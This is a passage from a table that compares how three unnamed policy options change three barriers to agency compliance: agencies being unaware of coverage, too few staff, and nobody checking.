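| Agencies do not know that they are covered | Little change | Large gain, mostly at small agencies | Some gain, since the notice also reveals coverage |
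| Too few staff | Little change | Little change | Little change, or more thin products |
| Nobody checks | Gain only if someone checks on the lead | Little change | Large gain |
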